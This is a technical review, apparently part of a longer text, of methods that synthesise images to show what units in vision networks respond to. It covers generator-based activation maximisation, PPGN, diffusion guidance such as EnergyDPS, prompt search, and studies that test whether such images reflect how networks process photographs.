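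The two-pixel example cannot produce such a shift, because its answer points along $(1, 0.9)$ at every activation. The shift requires a unit that responds to different things by different amounts. Suppose court scenes give an activation of 1 and close-ups of balls give 3, but court scenes are 100 times as common. Under the tilted distribution, the ratio of balls to courts is $0.01\,e^{2\beta}$, so courts outnumber balls by about 14 to 1 at $\beta = 1$, and balls outnumber courts by about 4 to 1 at $\beta = 3$. Increasing $\beta$ therefore shifts the distribution from common inputs that activate the unit a little towards the inputs that activate it most.

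The court therefore seems to contribute to the activation. In the first example, the right pixel could never raise the activation without the left one, but here the feature responded somewhat to images with no clear ball. Pasting a ball onto an unrelated background and removing the ball from a court would test this more directly.

Gradient ascent would presumably show only the ball, and the few dataset examples with the highest activations might do the same. Zhou and colleagues offer the tennis feature as a single example, so it does not show how often a feature's apparent meaning changes with its activation.

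## Gradient ascent through a generator network

A search over pixels needs a prior, and a trained decoder can supply one, because most of the images it produces look roughly like photographs. The search then changes the decoder's input instead of the pixels. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, called this combination DGN-AM, short for deep generator network activation maximisation. Their generator $G$ is the sharp decoder that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained in 2016 to invert a layer of CaffeNet. It normally receives the representation of a real photograph. In DGN-AM it receives an invented one, called the *code* $\phi$:

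1. Start from a random code.
2. Decode it into an image and run the image through the target network, which contains the unit.
3. Backpropagate from the unit's activation to the pixels, and then through the generator to the code.
4. Change the code to raise the activation, and shrink it slightly.
5. Clip every entry of the code to its natural range, and return to step 2.

The weights of both networks stay fixed. The objective is

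$$\max_{\phi}\; a(G(\phi)) - \lambda \lVert \phi \rVert$$

with $\lambda = 0.005$. The natural range of an entry runs from 0, because activations in this layer cannot be negative, to three times the entry's standard deviation on real photographs. The clipping is a crude prior on codes, but it improves the images substantially.

Searching over codes changes the direction of the search. If $J$ is the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each code entry, a small step along the code's gradient changes the image in proportion to

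$$J J^\top \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

In the two-pixel example, suppose a linear generator turns independent code entries of variance 1 into pictures with the right correlation. Then $JJ^\top = \Sigma$. For the unit that responds only to the left pixel, plain ascent moves along $(1, 0)$, but ascent through the generator moves along $(1, 0.9)$, the direction that a prior matching the data would also favour. The squared length of the code equals the squared Mahalanobis distance of the picture, so penalising long codes penalises improbable pictures. CaffeNet's activations are neither independent nor Gaussian, so in DGN-AM the penalty is only a rough substitute for the true distribution.

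For class units, the images had more natural colours and more coherent objects than those from earlier methods. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was. They therefore chose the penalty, step size and number of steps that gave the best-looking images, so some of the realism comes from this selection. They also compared the synthetic images with the closest training photographs in each class, measured both in pixels and in the representations at CaffeNet's eight layers, and found no sign of copying.

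### Which layer to invert

Nguyen and colleagues compared generators for two convolutional layers with generators for the fully connected layers FC6 and FC7. Codes for the convolutional layers typically gave images full of repeated fragments, while codes for the fully connected layers gave coherent objects. FC6 gave the best images.

The ranking is reversed for reconstruction, where early layers give much better images. This may be because the early representation of a photograph already has a consistent layout, whereas DGN-AM has to construct every entry. Each entry in a convolutional layer describes one small region, unlike an entry in FC6, which depends on the whole image. A search in a convolutional layer therefore has to keep many regions consistent with one another, for example on whether the picture contains one robin or four. Convolutional codes also have many more entries, which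 may make them harder to optimise. Nguyen and colleagues did not test either explanation.

In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) searched the same family of generators without using gradients, which are unavailable for living neurons. Generators for several layers reached similarly high activations, so the choice of layer seems to affect how the images look more than how strongly they excite the unit.

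### Targets other than the inverted network

The target network can differ from the one the generator inverts. DGN-AM worked well on a scene classifier with nearly the same architecture as the inverted network, even though the generator had trained on ImageNet and the classes were scenes such as ballrooms and jail cells. It gave less sharp images for a heavily modified network that classifies human actions in video frames. Quality fell further for two ImageNet classifiers with more different architectures. GoogLeNet's images were worse than CaffeNet's, and the 50-layer ResNet's were worse still.

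The mismatch between the architectures may be responsible, or the gradient may become less useful as it passes through more layers. Training a new generator for each target would avoid the mismatch but take considerable compute.

Low activation probably doesn't explain DGN-AM's worse images. Xiao and Kreiman tested 100 units at each of four depths in five ImageNet classifiers, using the generator for CaffeNet's FC6. In 18 of these 20 layers, the synthetic images typically excited the units more than the best of 1.4 million photographs did. For CaffeNet's own "goldfish" unit, the synthetic image reached an activation of 72, compared with 41 for the best photograph. Their search used no gradients, so poor gradients could not have limited it. They did not measure image quality, however, so the reason for DGN-AM's worse images remains unclear.

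### Separating the unit from the generator

Even if the image for "table lamp" shows a complete lamp, the unit may respond only to the shade, with the generator adding the rest, just as earlier decoders added colours. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a more powerful prior may therefore be more likely to produce misleading images.

The DGN-AM paper tests this with units whose preferences should be unnatural. Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes. Half were the ordinary ImageNet classes, and the other half contained altered versions of the same photographs:

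- The first network's altered photographs were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order.
- The second network's had their colour channels swapped, from red, green and blue to blue, red and green.
- The third network's were blurred.

They then visualised both halves with the same generator, trained only on ordinary photographs. The images for ordinary classes mostly had coherent objects, natural colours and sharp detail. The images for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail. Within each network, the generator and the search were the same for both halves, so the difference must come from the units.

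The generator can draw such images even though it was trained on photographs. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* attributes this flexibility to its training. The generator learned to decode the codes of real photographs, and codes far from these can produce arbitrary combinations of contours, colours and textures.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why some images do not show a whole object. For many dog breeds, DGN-AM produces patches of fur instead of a dog on four legs. They took five such classes and moved the *canonical* photographs, those showing the whole object in a standard view, into five new classes. They then balanced the class sizes and trained a network on all 1,005 classes. DGN-AM produced canonical images for the new classes' units, such as an entire school bus with wheels and windows and a terrier standing on its feet.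 The images for the units trained on the remaining photographs were much like the earlier ones.

The proportion of canonical photographs in the original classes fits this result:

| Images from DGN-AM | Canonical photographs in the class |
|---|---|
| Usually not canonical | School bus 2%, tabby cat 3%, Irish terrier 4%, hartebeest 6%, cup 18% |
| Often canonical | Joystick 19%, lipstick 29%, table lamp 31%, beacon 39%, brambling 49% |

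The fur patches therefore reflect what the units learned, and the generator can draw whole dogs. But the proportion may not be the only factor, since "cup" and "joystick" have nearly the same proportion but different outcomes.

The images also change as the target network trains, although the generator stays the same. Early in training, the image for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean. After about 300,000 training steps, it showed the clothing itself.

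These experiments also provide evidence about whether classifiers learn only local cues, which the scattered pieces of bell pepper did not settle. The same generator produces cut-up objects for one unit and whole objects for another, so class units must carry some information about layout.

### What the controls leave untested

The altered classes are a favourable test. Each network was trained to distinguish ordinary photographs from altered ones of the same objects, which made its units sensitive to layout, colour order or sharpness. The results therefore show that the generator does not override a strong preference, but not what it adds when a unit has no preference, as with the pixel that doesn't affect the unit in the two-pixel example. Nguyen and colleagues also judged the results by eye.

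An object's absence from a generated image can be more informative than what the image shows, provided that the generator could have drawn the object. The 2019 survey describes a search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches but no birds, although ImageNet contains many birds. Nguyen and colleagues then removed the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch. The network's caption still mentioned a bird, which confirmed that the network had learned to associate branches with birds.

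All the controls used class units, for which researchers know the training images, but hidden units have no such reference. For those, Nguyen and colleagues could only compare DGN-AM with other methods, and the results often agreed. In the scene classifier, the images for hidden units matched the labels people had given to the parts of photographs that excited each unit. One unit labeled "TV screens" also produced images of people on television. But DGN-AM drew human and animal faces badly, and an earlier method with hand-written priors did better.

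A generator can produce a clear image even when it cannot produce the kind of image that most activates a unit. Suppose a generator for the two-pixel pictures has a single code entry $\phi$, limited to 2, and can produce only pictures of the form $(\phi, 0.9\phi)$. For a unit that computes $x_1$, the search returns $(2, 1.8)$, with an activation of 2. For a unit that computes $x_1 - x_2$, the search returns the same picture, even though a darker right pixel would increase the activation. The activation is only 0.2, and about a third of ordinary pictures activate the unit more strongly. A pixel search limited to pictures of the same length would find $(1.9, -1.9)$, with an activation of 3.8.

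Comparing the activation with those that real images produce would therefore reveal the failure. For example, Xiao and Kreiman's synthetic images did not significantly outperform the best of 10,000 random photographs in the early layers they tested in Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. The generator may be unable to produce the patterns that most activate these units, or the search may have failed to find them. But the comparison, like a re-encoding check, cannot detect details that the generator adds without affecting the unit.

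Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, compared DGN-AM's generator with BigGAN, which draws realistic objects. BigGAN's images are much closer to ImageNet photographs, with an FID of about 10 instead of 197, but BigGAN was also more restrictive. When Wang and Ponce tried to reproduce arbitrary photographs, it tended to draw objects whatever the target, and DGN-AM's generator was much more accurate. DGN-AM's generator also reached higher activations than BigGAN in every layer of the artificial networks they tested, even for class units.

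Wang and Ponce also used the responses of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques to guide both generators. For one recording site, DGN-AM's generator produced a brown curved surface, while BigGAN produced a bird-like animal on grass. The two images excited the site about equally, and the bird's neck had a curved edge similar to the surface's. Someone who saw only the second image might have concluded that the site responds to birds.

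Across 154 pairs of searches, the two generators' images for the same site were more similar than their images for different sites, with average similarities of 0.414 and 0.397 as measured by a pretrained network. The difference is statistically significant but very small, so the overall appearance of an image depends heavily on the generator. Similarities between the images were mostly local. Wang and Ponce recommend using several generators to avoid overinterpreting any one generator's prior. As with decoders, agreement is weaker evidence if the generators were trained on the same photographs.

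### Plug and Play Generative Networks

DGN-AM's images for a unit also tend to resemble one another. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, different random starts lead to close-ups of a few flowers against a green background. The nine photographs that most excite the unit look similar, but random photographs of cardoons vary much more. Exciting a second unit at the same time gives some variety. For example, combining "prison" with "candles" gives a prison at night.

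Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, instead replaced the crude prior on codes with a learned one. Their method, PPGN, updates the code by

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t + \epsilon_1 \big(R(\phi_t) - \phi_t\big) + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log P_c(G(\phi_t))}{\partial \phi_t} + \epsilon_3 n_t$$

where $P_c$ is the target network's probability for the class and $n_t$ is random noise. The first correction moves the code towards more common codes, the second raises the probability of the class, and the noise helps the search move between different images.

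$R$ is a *denoising autoencoder*, a network that learns to recover a code after someone has added noise to it. If the noise has a small variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\frac{R(\phi) - \phi}{\sigma^2} \approx \frac{\partial \log p(\phi)}{\partial \phi}$$

so the correction points towards higher probability. For example, suppose codes are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.01. The best estimate of the original code is the noisy one divided by 1.01. A noisy code of 2 therefore becomes about 1.98, and dividing the change by 0.01 gives −1.98. The exact slope of the log-density at 2 is −2.

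A separate autoencoder trained on FC6 codes gave images no better than DGN-AM's. It worked well to instead decode the code with the generator and then re-encode the image with CaffeNet, so that $R(\phi) = \Phi(G(\phi))$. This turns the re-encoding check into a prior. If no image has the representation $\phi$, decoding and re-encoding will change it, and the update moves the code towards the result. The best images came from a generator trained without added noise, so the formula above does not strictly apply. However, codes with added noise of up to 20% of the mean activation still decoded to similar images.

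In theory, with suitable step sizes, equal for the prior and the class, this procedure draws samples from the exponentially tilted distribution of the previous section, with $\log P_c$ as the activation and $\beta = 1$. Nguyen and colleagues found that other settings worked better, and used $\epsilon_1 = 10^{-5}$, $\epsilon_2 = 1$ and $\epsilon_3 = 10^{-17}$. Their samples therefore favour images that the classifier confidently assigns to the class, and do not follow the natural distribution.

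Even with this tiny weight, the prior affects the search. A search for planetariums without the prior stayed on nearly the same image for many steps, while a search with it moved from one planetarium to another, even though the noise was negligible. With a much larger $\epsilon_1$, the prior overrode the class, and the search moved among generic images.

PPGN's images are still less varied than photographs. Images of the same class had an average similarity score of 0.23, compared with 0.10 for real photographs. A separate classifier recognised 60% of PPGN's images and 76% of the photographs. Nguyen and colleagues give no such figures for DGN-AM, so the claim that PPGN's images are more varied than DGN-AM's rests on visual comparison.

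The variety of PPGN's images is most useful for hidden units. For an AlexNet unit that earlier work had identified as a face detector, PPGN produced human faces from different angles, dogs' faces, masks, and houses whose windows resemble eye sockets. Showing the unit real photographs of such houses would test whether they activate it too. PPGN and DGN-AM use generators trained in much the same way, so the varied faces also suggest that DGN-AM's trouble with faces came at least partly from its search.

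When Nguyen and colleagues used a captioning network as the target, PPGN produced poor images for captions about people or giraffes, neither of which is an ImageNet category. The failure was obvious because they could compare each image with its caption, but a researcher studying a hidden unit that responded to giraffes would have no caption to compare with the image.

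## Steering a diffusion model towards a unit

A diffusion model already supplies two parts of PPGN's update, the step towards more common images and the noise, so a researcher only has to add the step that raises the unit's activation.

A diffusion model learns from photographs mixed with random noise. For a photograph $x_0$ and noise $\varepsilon$, the mixture at noise level $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; \varepsilon$$

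where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (an almost clean photograph) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). A network $\varepsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise from the mixture. Solving the equation for the photograph then gives an estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the clean image, moves a small step towards that estimate, adds fresh noise and repeats, often 1,000 times. Because the network is trained to minimize squared error, the estimate $\hat{x}_0$ is roughly the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. It is blurry at first and sharpens as the noise disappears.

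### Adding the unit's gradient at each step

EnergyDPS, which Zhou and colleagues published in May 2026, uses this process to draw approximate samples from the exponentially tilted distribution. Each step works as follows:

1. Estimate the clean image $\hat{x}_0$ from the current noisy image $x_t$.
2. Take the ordinary denoising step, which gives $x'_{t-1}$.
3. Measure the unit's activation $s(\hat{x}_0)$ and backpropagate through both the target network and the diffusion model to $x_t$.
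4. Add the gradient to the result of the ordinary step:

$$x_{t-1} = x'_{t-1} + \zeta_t\, \beta\, \nabla_{x_t} s(\hat{x}_0)$$

Here $\zeta_t$ is a step size and $\beta$ is the strength of the tilt. The method measures the activation on the estimated clean image because the target network normally receives clean images. The method needs no training, so one diffusion model works for every unit that has a gradient.

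Backpropagating through the diffusion model also changes the direction of the gradient, much as a generator does in DGN-AM. In the two-pixel example, where the unit depends only on the left pixel, the direction has an exact formula, which gives $(1, 0.90)$ when $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$, $(1, 0.76)$ at 0.5 and $(1, 0.05)$ at 0.99. Early in denoising, the guidance therefore brightens both pixels together, as they vary in the data. Near the end, it is almost the plain gradient $(1, 0)$, and few denoising steps remain to correct what it adds.

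To sample exactly from the tilted distribution, one would have to replace $\beta s(\hat{x}_0)$ with

$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[ e^{\beta s(x_0)} \mid x_t \right]$$

which depends on all the clean images that could lie behind the noise. For Gaussian data and a linear unit, as in the two-pixel example, the two expressions have the same gradient. In general they differ. Take the toy layer that outputs the larger of two pixels, with data consisting only of $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. Early on, the estimated clean picture is close to $(2, 2)$, with an activation of 2, although both possible pictures have an activation of 4. The guidance then pushes for an increase that isn't needed. Other researchers train a separate network to predict the exact term, but Zhou and colleagues point out that every unit and every value of $\beta$ would need its own network.

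In practice, they also depart from the tilted distribution by switching the guidance off at any step where the activation exceeds a set limit. This prevents extreme values but should also make the activations cluster near the target more than a true tilt would.

Stronger guidance moves the images further from what the diffusion model normally generates. For a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes, Zhou and colleagues compared sets of 2,000 guided and unguided images using kernel inception distance, a metric related to FID. The distance between two unguided sets was 0.32. The distance between guided and unguided sets was 29.7 at a mean activation of 6.2, 49.5 at 10.3, and 64.7 at 16.2. Some increase is expected, because any set of heart-shaped images differs from a general set. We can't determine from these distances whether the images moved further than the feature required.

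### Guiding towards a whole representation

Shirahama and colleagues apply the same idea to inversion, with the method they call a decoder although it runs on gradients. They guide Stable Diffusion, which denoises a compressed code $z_t$ and converts it to pixels at the end. At each step, they convert the estimated clean code into an image $\hat{x}_t$, compare its representation with the target $\Phi_0$, and change the predicted noise:

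$$\varepsilon'_\theta = \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + w\, \nabla_{z_t} \lVert \Phi(\hat{x}_t) - \Phi_0 \rVert^2$$

The denoising step subtracts the predicted noise, so adding the gradient there moves the code towards a smaller distance.

The guidance is very strong. Shirahama and colleagues scale the gradient to four times the length of the predicted noise. They also repeat each step, adding some noise back between repeats. The first five steps, which largely fix the layout, get 1,000 repeats each, and the other 995 get eight each, for a total of about 13,000 updates per image.

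They tested the method on 200 photographs, half from ImageNet and half from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. For ResNet-50, the average squared distances from the target representation were:

| Image | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| Guided diffusion, closest image in each run | 8.6 |
| Guided diffusion, final image | 24.4 |
| Nearest other real photograph | 70.7 |
| Trained diffusion decoder | 277 |

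The main result of 8.6 is better because it uses the closest image from each run, but even the final images are much closer than the nearest photograph. The trained decoder comes from Bordes and colleagues, and it matched its targets less well for a classifier trained with labels than for other encoders.

People saw much less difference between the two methods. Three graduate students rated how well each image matched the original photograph, from 1 (unrecognisable) to 4 (acceptably similar). On MS-COCO, guided diffusion averaged 2.22 and the trained decoder 1.86. On ImageNet, which the decoder had trained on, both averaged 2.40, even though guided diffusion matched the representation more than ten times as closely.

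One image, guided towards CLIP's representation of a grey fox, closely matched that representation, but the students could not recognise a fox in it. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that CLIP generalises poorly about grey foxes. But even if CLIP represents a concept well, guidance this strong could find an unnatural image that produces the same representation, as searches for metamers do.

The target can also be a vector that no photograph produces. CLIP encodes captions into the same space as images, so Shirahama and colleagues used the vectors of 100 captions as targets. The resulting images looked nothing like the photographs the captions described. Caption vectors are about five times as long as image vectors, but shortening them helped only slightly, making some of the objects barely recognisable. Making an image's own vector 20% longer or shorter did little harm. The researchers conclude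 that no real images lie near the caption vectors. The images made from the shortened vectors hardly showed the scenes, yet their average cosine similarity to the captions was 0.65, compared with 0.25 for the photographs.

### One representation under three priors

A direct way to see what a prior adds is to invert the same representation several times with different priors. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment*, do this as part of a study that reconstructs what people saw from recordings of their brain activity (EEG). They use three methods:

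- *Pixel search* changes the pixels directly for 2,500 steps. It has no explicit prior, although it compares random crops of the image with the target.
- *An untrained network* produces the image, and the search changes the network's weights for 3,000 steps. The network has never seen a photograph, but its convolutions produce smooth, connected shapes more easily than pixel noise.
- *Guided diffusion* takes 1,000 denoising steps with a model trained on ImageNet.

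The targets were the representations of four photographs (a croissant, a dalmatian, an orange and a sailboat) in several encoders, along with predictions of these representations from one person's EEG. Stronger priors made the images more plausible but could also change an object's identity, pose or position. Weaker priors made the differences between encoders clearer. With the untrained network, images from a version of CLIP showed parts of objects, while those from DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, mainly showed contours.

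Some errors persisted under the stronger priors. The EEG prediction for the dalmatian produced a dog with stripes, which remained in the more natural-looking images. A diffusion model trained on photographs should favour spots, so the stripes probably came from the predicted representation. Details that appear only under the strongest prior are more suspect.

This comparison is only an illustration. Li and colleagues chose the four photographs from eight candidates because inversions of them from another encoder looked good, and they judged the results by eye. The three methods also differ in how they measure distance and crop images, so the prior may not explain every difference in the results.

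### Searching over prompts

Instead of guiding each denoising step, one can search for a text prompt whose images excite the unit. The objective is

$$\max_c \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid c)}\left[ s(x) \right]$$

where $p(x \mid c)$ is the distribution of images that the diffusion model draws for prompt $c$. The gradient runs from the unit through the whole generation process to the prompt. DiffExplainer, which Pennisi and colleagues introduced in 2024, optimises a *soft prompt*, a few vectors that take the place of words but need not correspond to any word.

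Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, search for real words instead, so that people can read the prompt as well as look at the images:

1. Give BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, a phrase with several blanks, preceded by a few trainable vectors.
2. Pick a word for each blank from BERT's output, using a form of random sampling that still lets gradients through.
3. Generate an image from the completed phrase with Stable Diffusion and run it through the classifier.
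4. Backpropagate from the classifier to the trainable vectors, which are the only thing that changes.

This gradient was too weak to work well alone, so DEXTER also records which word has given the best results in each blank and trains BERT's output towards that word.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested prompts for 30 ImageNet classes by generating 100 images per class and counting how many activated the class. DEXTER averaged 75.4 out of 100, compared with 64.7 for a prompt containing only the class name. Without the extra training signal, DEXTER averaged 11.8. Prompts based on DiffExplainer averaged 39.8, but these were captions, which may lose some of the information in its soft prompts.

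Most of DEXTER's advantage over the class name came from the 15 classes whose annotated cues were incidental, such as a typical background. The average for those classes rose from 43 to 63, compared with 86 to 88 for the other 15. This makes sense because a class name is enough to draw the object but doesn't specify a misleading background. For "dog sled", none of the five most important features in one classifier included a sled.

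Carnemolla and colleagues also asked 100 people to compare the two methods' images with heatmaps of the parts of photographs the classifier relies on. People more often said that DEXTER's images matched the heatmaps in meaning or context, and that DiffExplainer's matched in shape, texture or colour. DEXTER's real words may convey meaning and context better, while DiffExplainer's soft prompts can carry visual details that are hard to name.

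#### Why wording limits the result

Changing the prompt can only switch between the distributions that the diffusion model associates with prompts. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for pictures with a diagonal layout and 0 for all others, and a tenth of the pictures of each subject are diagonal. If prompts can specify the subject but not the layout, every prompt gives a mean activation of 0.1. The exponentially tilted distribution with $\beta = 4.4$ raises the mean to 0.9 and leaves the mix of subjects unchanged.

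Zhou and colleagues apply the earlier derivation of the tilted distribution to prompts. If the distribution $q$ of a prompt's images has a mean activation at least as high as that of $q_\beta$, it diverges from natural images by at least $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert q_\beta)$ more than $q_\beta$ does. This extra divergence is small if some prompt describes the unit well and large otherwise. Soft prompts widen the choice, but their vectors still pass through a text encoder trained on captions.

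Text guidance can also displace the content that guidance by the unit alone would produce. Zhou and colleagues guided images towards both a feature and a detailed description of a great white shark. They compared four images with nearly the same feature activation, between 16.1 and 17.7. As the score for matching the description rose from 4 to 41, the content of the images changed markedly. A high activation therefore doesn't guarantee that the feature determined what an image shows.

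### The comparison on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO, the phase-based gradient ascent method, and with DiffExplainer. They trained a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, on an intermediate layer of a convolutional version of DINOv3, and randomly chose 100 of its strongly activating features. For each feature, they tuned every method to reach about the same activation as the four ImageNet photographs that activate it most.

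QualiCLIP and NRQM score image quality automatically, without a reference image. For the ratings, four people and two AI models were shown four images at a time without being told which method produced them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear the shared concept was, from 1 (none visible) to 4 (very clear).

| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
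| QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| Human mean, as published | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters put EnergyDPS first, which is the strongest evidence in its favour. The size of its advantage is much less certain, since the first person rated it 0.13 points above MACO and the third rated it 2.55 points above. The published human means match the averages for only the first three people. With all four included, the means are about 2.02 for MACO, 1.79 for DiffExplainer and 2.88 for EnergyDPS, which moves MACO ahead of DiffExplainer. Four people are too few to determine how those two rank.

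The ratings measure whether four images share a clear concept, which may not be the concept that drives the feature. Four similar pictures of a dog would score well whatever feature they were meant to show. The raters' descriptions of EnergyDPS images also agreed slightly more with one another, but agreement has the same limitation. Nobody rated the dataset photographs that most activate each feature, so the study doesn't show whether EnergyDPS images are any clearer than those photographs.

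The MACO baseline may also differ from the original method. Zhou and colleagues describe it as optimising pixels directly, but the original optimises only the phases. If their implementation follows their description, it lacks the constraint that made MACO's images more natural.

The quality scores favour images that look like photographs, which a diffusion model trained on photographs produces almost by design. Even so, EnergyDPS only ties with DiffExplainer on NRQM. In a later layer, EnergyDPS was clearly ahead of MACO on NRQM, but their QualiCLIP scores were nearly the same (0.4283 and 0.4274). In an earlier layer, EnergyDPS led on both measures.

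QualiCLIP and NRQM scores are a poor guide to what a feature means. A model trained only on 70,000 faces scored higher than MACO on both measures, for features that can have nothing to do with faces. On the same 100 features, this faces-only prior lowered QualiCLIP but hardly changed NRQM. Zhou and colleagues take the drop as evidence that a narrow prior distorts the explanation.

Zhou and colleagues also tried DEXTER on one feature, which seems to respond to wing-like patterns. DEXTER's best image reached an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to the limits of real words, but this is not entirely convincing, since "wing" is an ordinary word. DEXTER's search was unstable on this feature, so it may have failed to find a suitable prompt. With only one feature tested, we cannot tell which explanation is correct.

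Results depend on the type of unit as well as the method. Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS to generate images for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then had GPT-5.4 rate them. The average rating was 2.90 for features and 2.24 for neurons. If a rating of at least 2.5 counts as success, the method succeeded for 74% of the features and 28% of the neurons. Some of the low-rated images may accurately depict neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

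### Visualising the diffusion model's own features

A diffusion model is itself a network with units to explain. In May 2026, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, adapted gradient ascent to Stable Diffusion with a method they call latent visualisation by optimisation. It searches over the compressed code that the model normally denoises:

1. Find up to three noise levels at which the feature is most often among the 20 most active ones, since a feature may have different roles early and late in denoising.
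2. Generate a starting image by *steering*, which means adding a large multiple of the feature's direction to the layer's activations while the model draws.
3. Encode this image as a code $z$.
4. Run $z$ through the model at the chosen noise level, with or without matching noise, and measure the feature.
5. Change $z$ to raise the activation, repeat for 100 steps, and convert the result into an image.

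Penalties keep the code's values mostly between −3 and 3, because the network that converts codes into images was rarely trained on values outside that range. The search also uses small random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, as in ordinary feature visualisation.

The search uses the diffusion model only to measure the feature and never to denoise the code, so no step pulls the code back towards natural images. It therefore lacks most of the benefit of a diffusion prior, which probably explains why the starting image matters so much. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski started from random noise instead, the search ended in noise for all 12 units they tested.

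Because the model draws the starting image under the feature's influence, the image could already show the concept that the search is meant to find. It also shows what the feature causes later in the model, which may differ from what activates it. In the two main examples, however, the steered images were mostly plain grey, beige or blue and showed no clear concept. The search turned one into coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right and the other into a human figure, so the starting image seems to have helped the search avoid noise without supplying the content.

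The feature with the diagonal strokes reached an activation of 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 when the model generates ordinary images. Two raw channels reached 14.3 and 11.7, compared with normal ranges of 3 to 5 and 2.5 to 3.5. One channel produced a mixture of fur, eyes and feathers, and the other produced butterfly shapes at one noise level and noise at the others. Szokalski and Modrzejewski describe the two channels' images as adversarial maxima, meaning inputs that excite a unit without showing what it normally detects. The diagonal feature was also at about three times its normal maximum, so its image may have the same problem even though it is clear.

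They attribute the improvement to the autoencoder, because its features gave much clearer images than the raw channels. The comparison is not fully controlled, since they tuned the penalties separately for the two kinds of unit. They chose the settings by eye, and for each unit they kept the better result from runs with and without added noise. In one case, stronger random transformations turned a muddy texture into cables, which also appeared in the dataset examples. Such agreement is weaker evidence if it also helped them choose the settings. The study covers one layer of one model and has no numerical measure of interpretability.

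The diagonal feature is still a good argument for synthesis. The dataset examples that activate it show many different subjects, and their shared layout is hard to notice without first seeing the synthetic image. This interpretation would also be easy to test by mirroring real images, which reverses the direction of their diagonals but keeps their subjects and colours. If the interpretation is right, the feature's activation should fall.

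## Whether synthesised images show what drives a unit

Mirroring photographs would test the interpretation of the diagonal feature because it measures the feature on new images. The re-encoding check can't test the interpretation because it measures a unit only on the image that the search produced. After gradient ascent, passing the check mainly shows that the search worked. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) points out that plain ascent on the pixels leads to adversarial patterns in ordinary networks. Such patterns also pass the check.

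Suppose a class unit for cats adds the activations of two hidden units. One detects fur, and the other responds to a fine speckle that photographs never contain. A photograph of a cat gives them activations of 5 and 0, while a noise pattern gives 0 and 5. The class unit's activation is 5 in both cases, so one has to look at the intermediate layers to notice the difference.

### Comparing the paths through the network

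Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested synthesised images on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. They used class units because researchers know what these units should respond to. For each of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, they made ten images with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Then they compared the activations these images produced in each layer with those produced by photographs of the same class.

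Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$. It ranks the activations within each of two images and gives 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Even photographs of unrelated objects have somewhat similar activations, so Geirhos and colleagues rescaled the result:

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{synthetic}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}$$

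Here $\rho_{\text{synthetic}}$ compares synthetic images with photographs of their class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ compares photographs within a class, and $\rho_{\text{different}}$ compares photographs from different classes. If the three correlations were 0.21, 0.30 and 0.20, the score would be 0.1.

The score was roughly zero through the first two thirds of the network's layers, where a synthesised image of a cat resembled photographs of cats no more than a photograph of a pizza did. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

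Geirhos and colleagues tested whether synthetic images and photographs produce different activations because the synthetic images are unlike the network's training images. They ran the network on photographs of objects that belong to no ImageNet class. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same unfamiliar kind of object had more similar activations than a synthetic image and a photograph of its class. So unfamiliarity of this degree doesn't explain the difference, although the synthetic images may be far more unusual than any photograph.

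Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a broad conclusion to draw from ten classes, one network and one method. The measure is also sensitive to layout, because it compares activations at the same positions in both images, and a synthetic image often repeats an object in several places. Photographs of a class vary in layout too, so the rescaling partly corrects for this.

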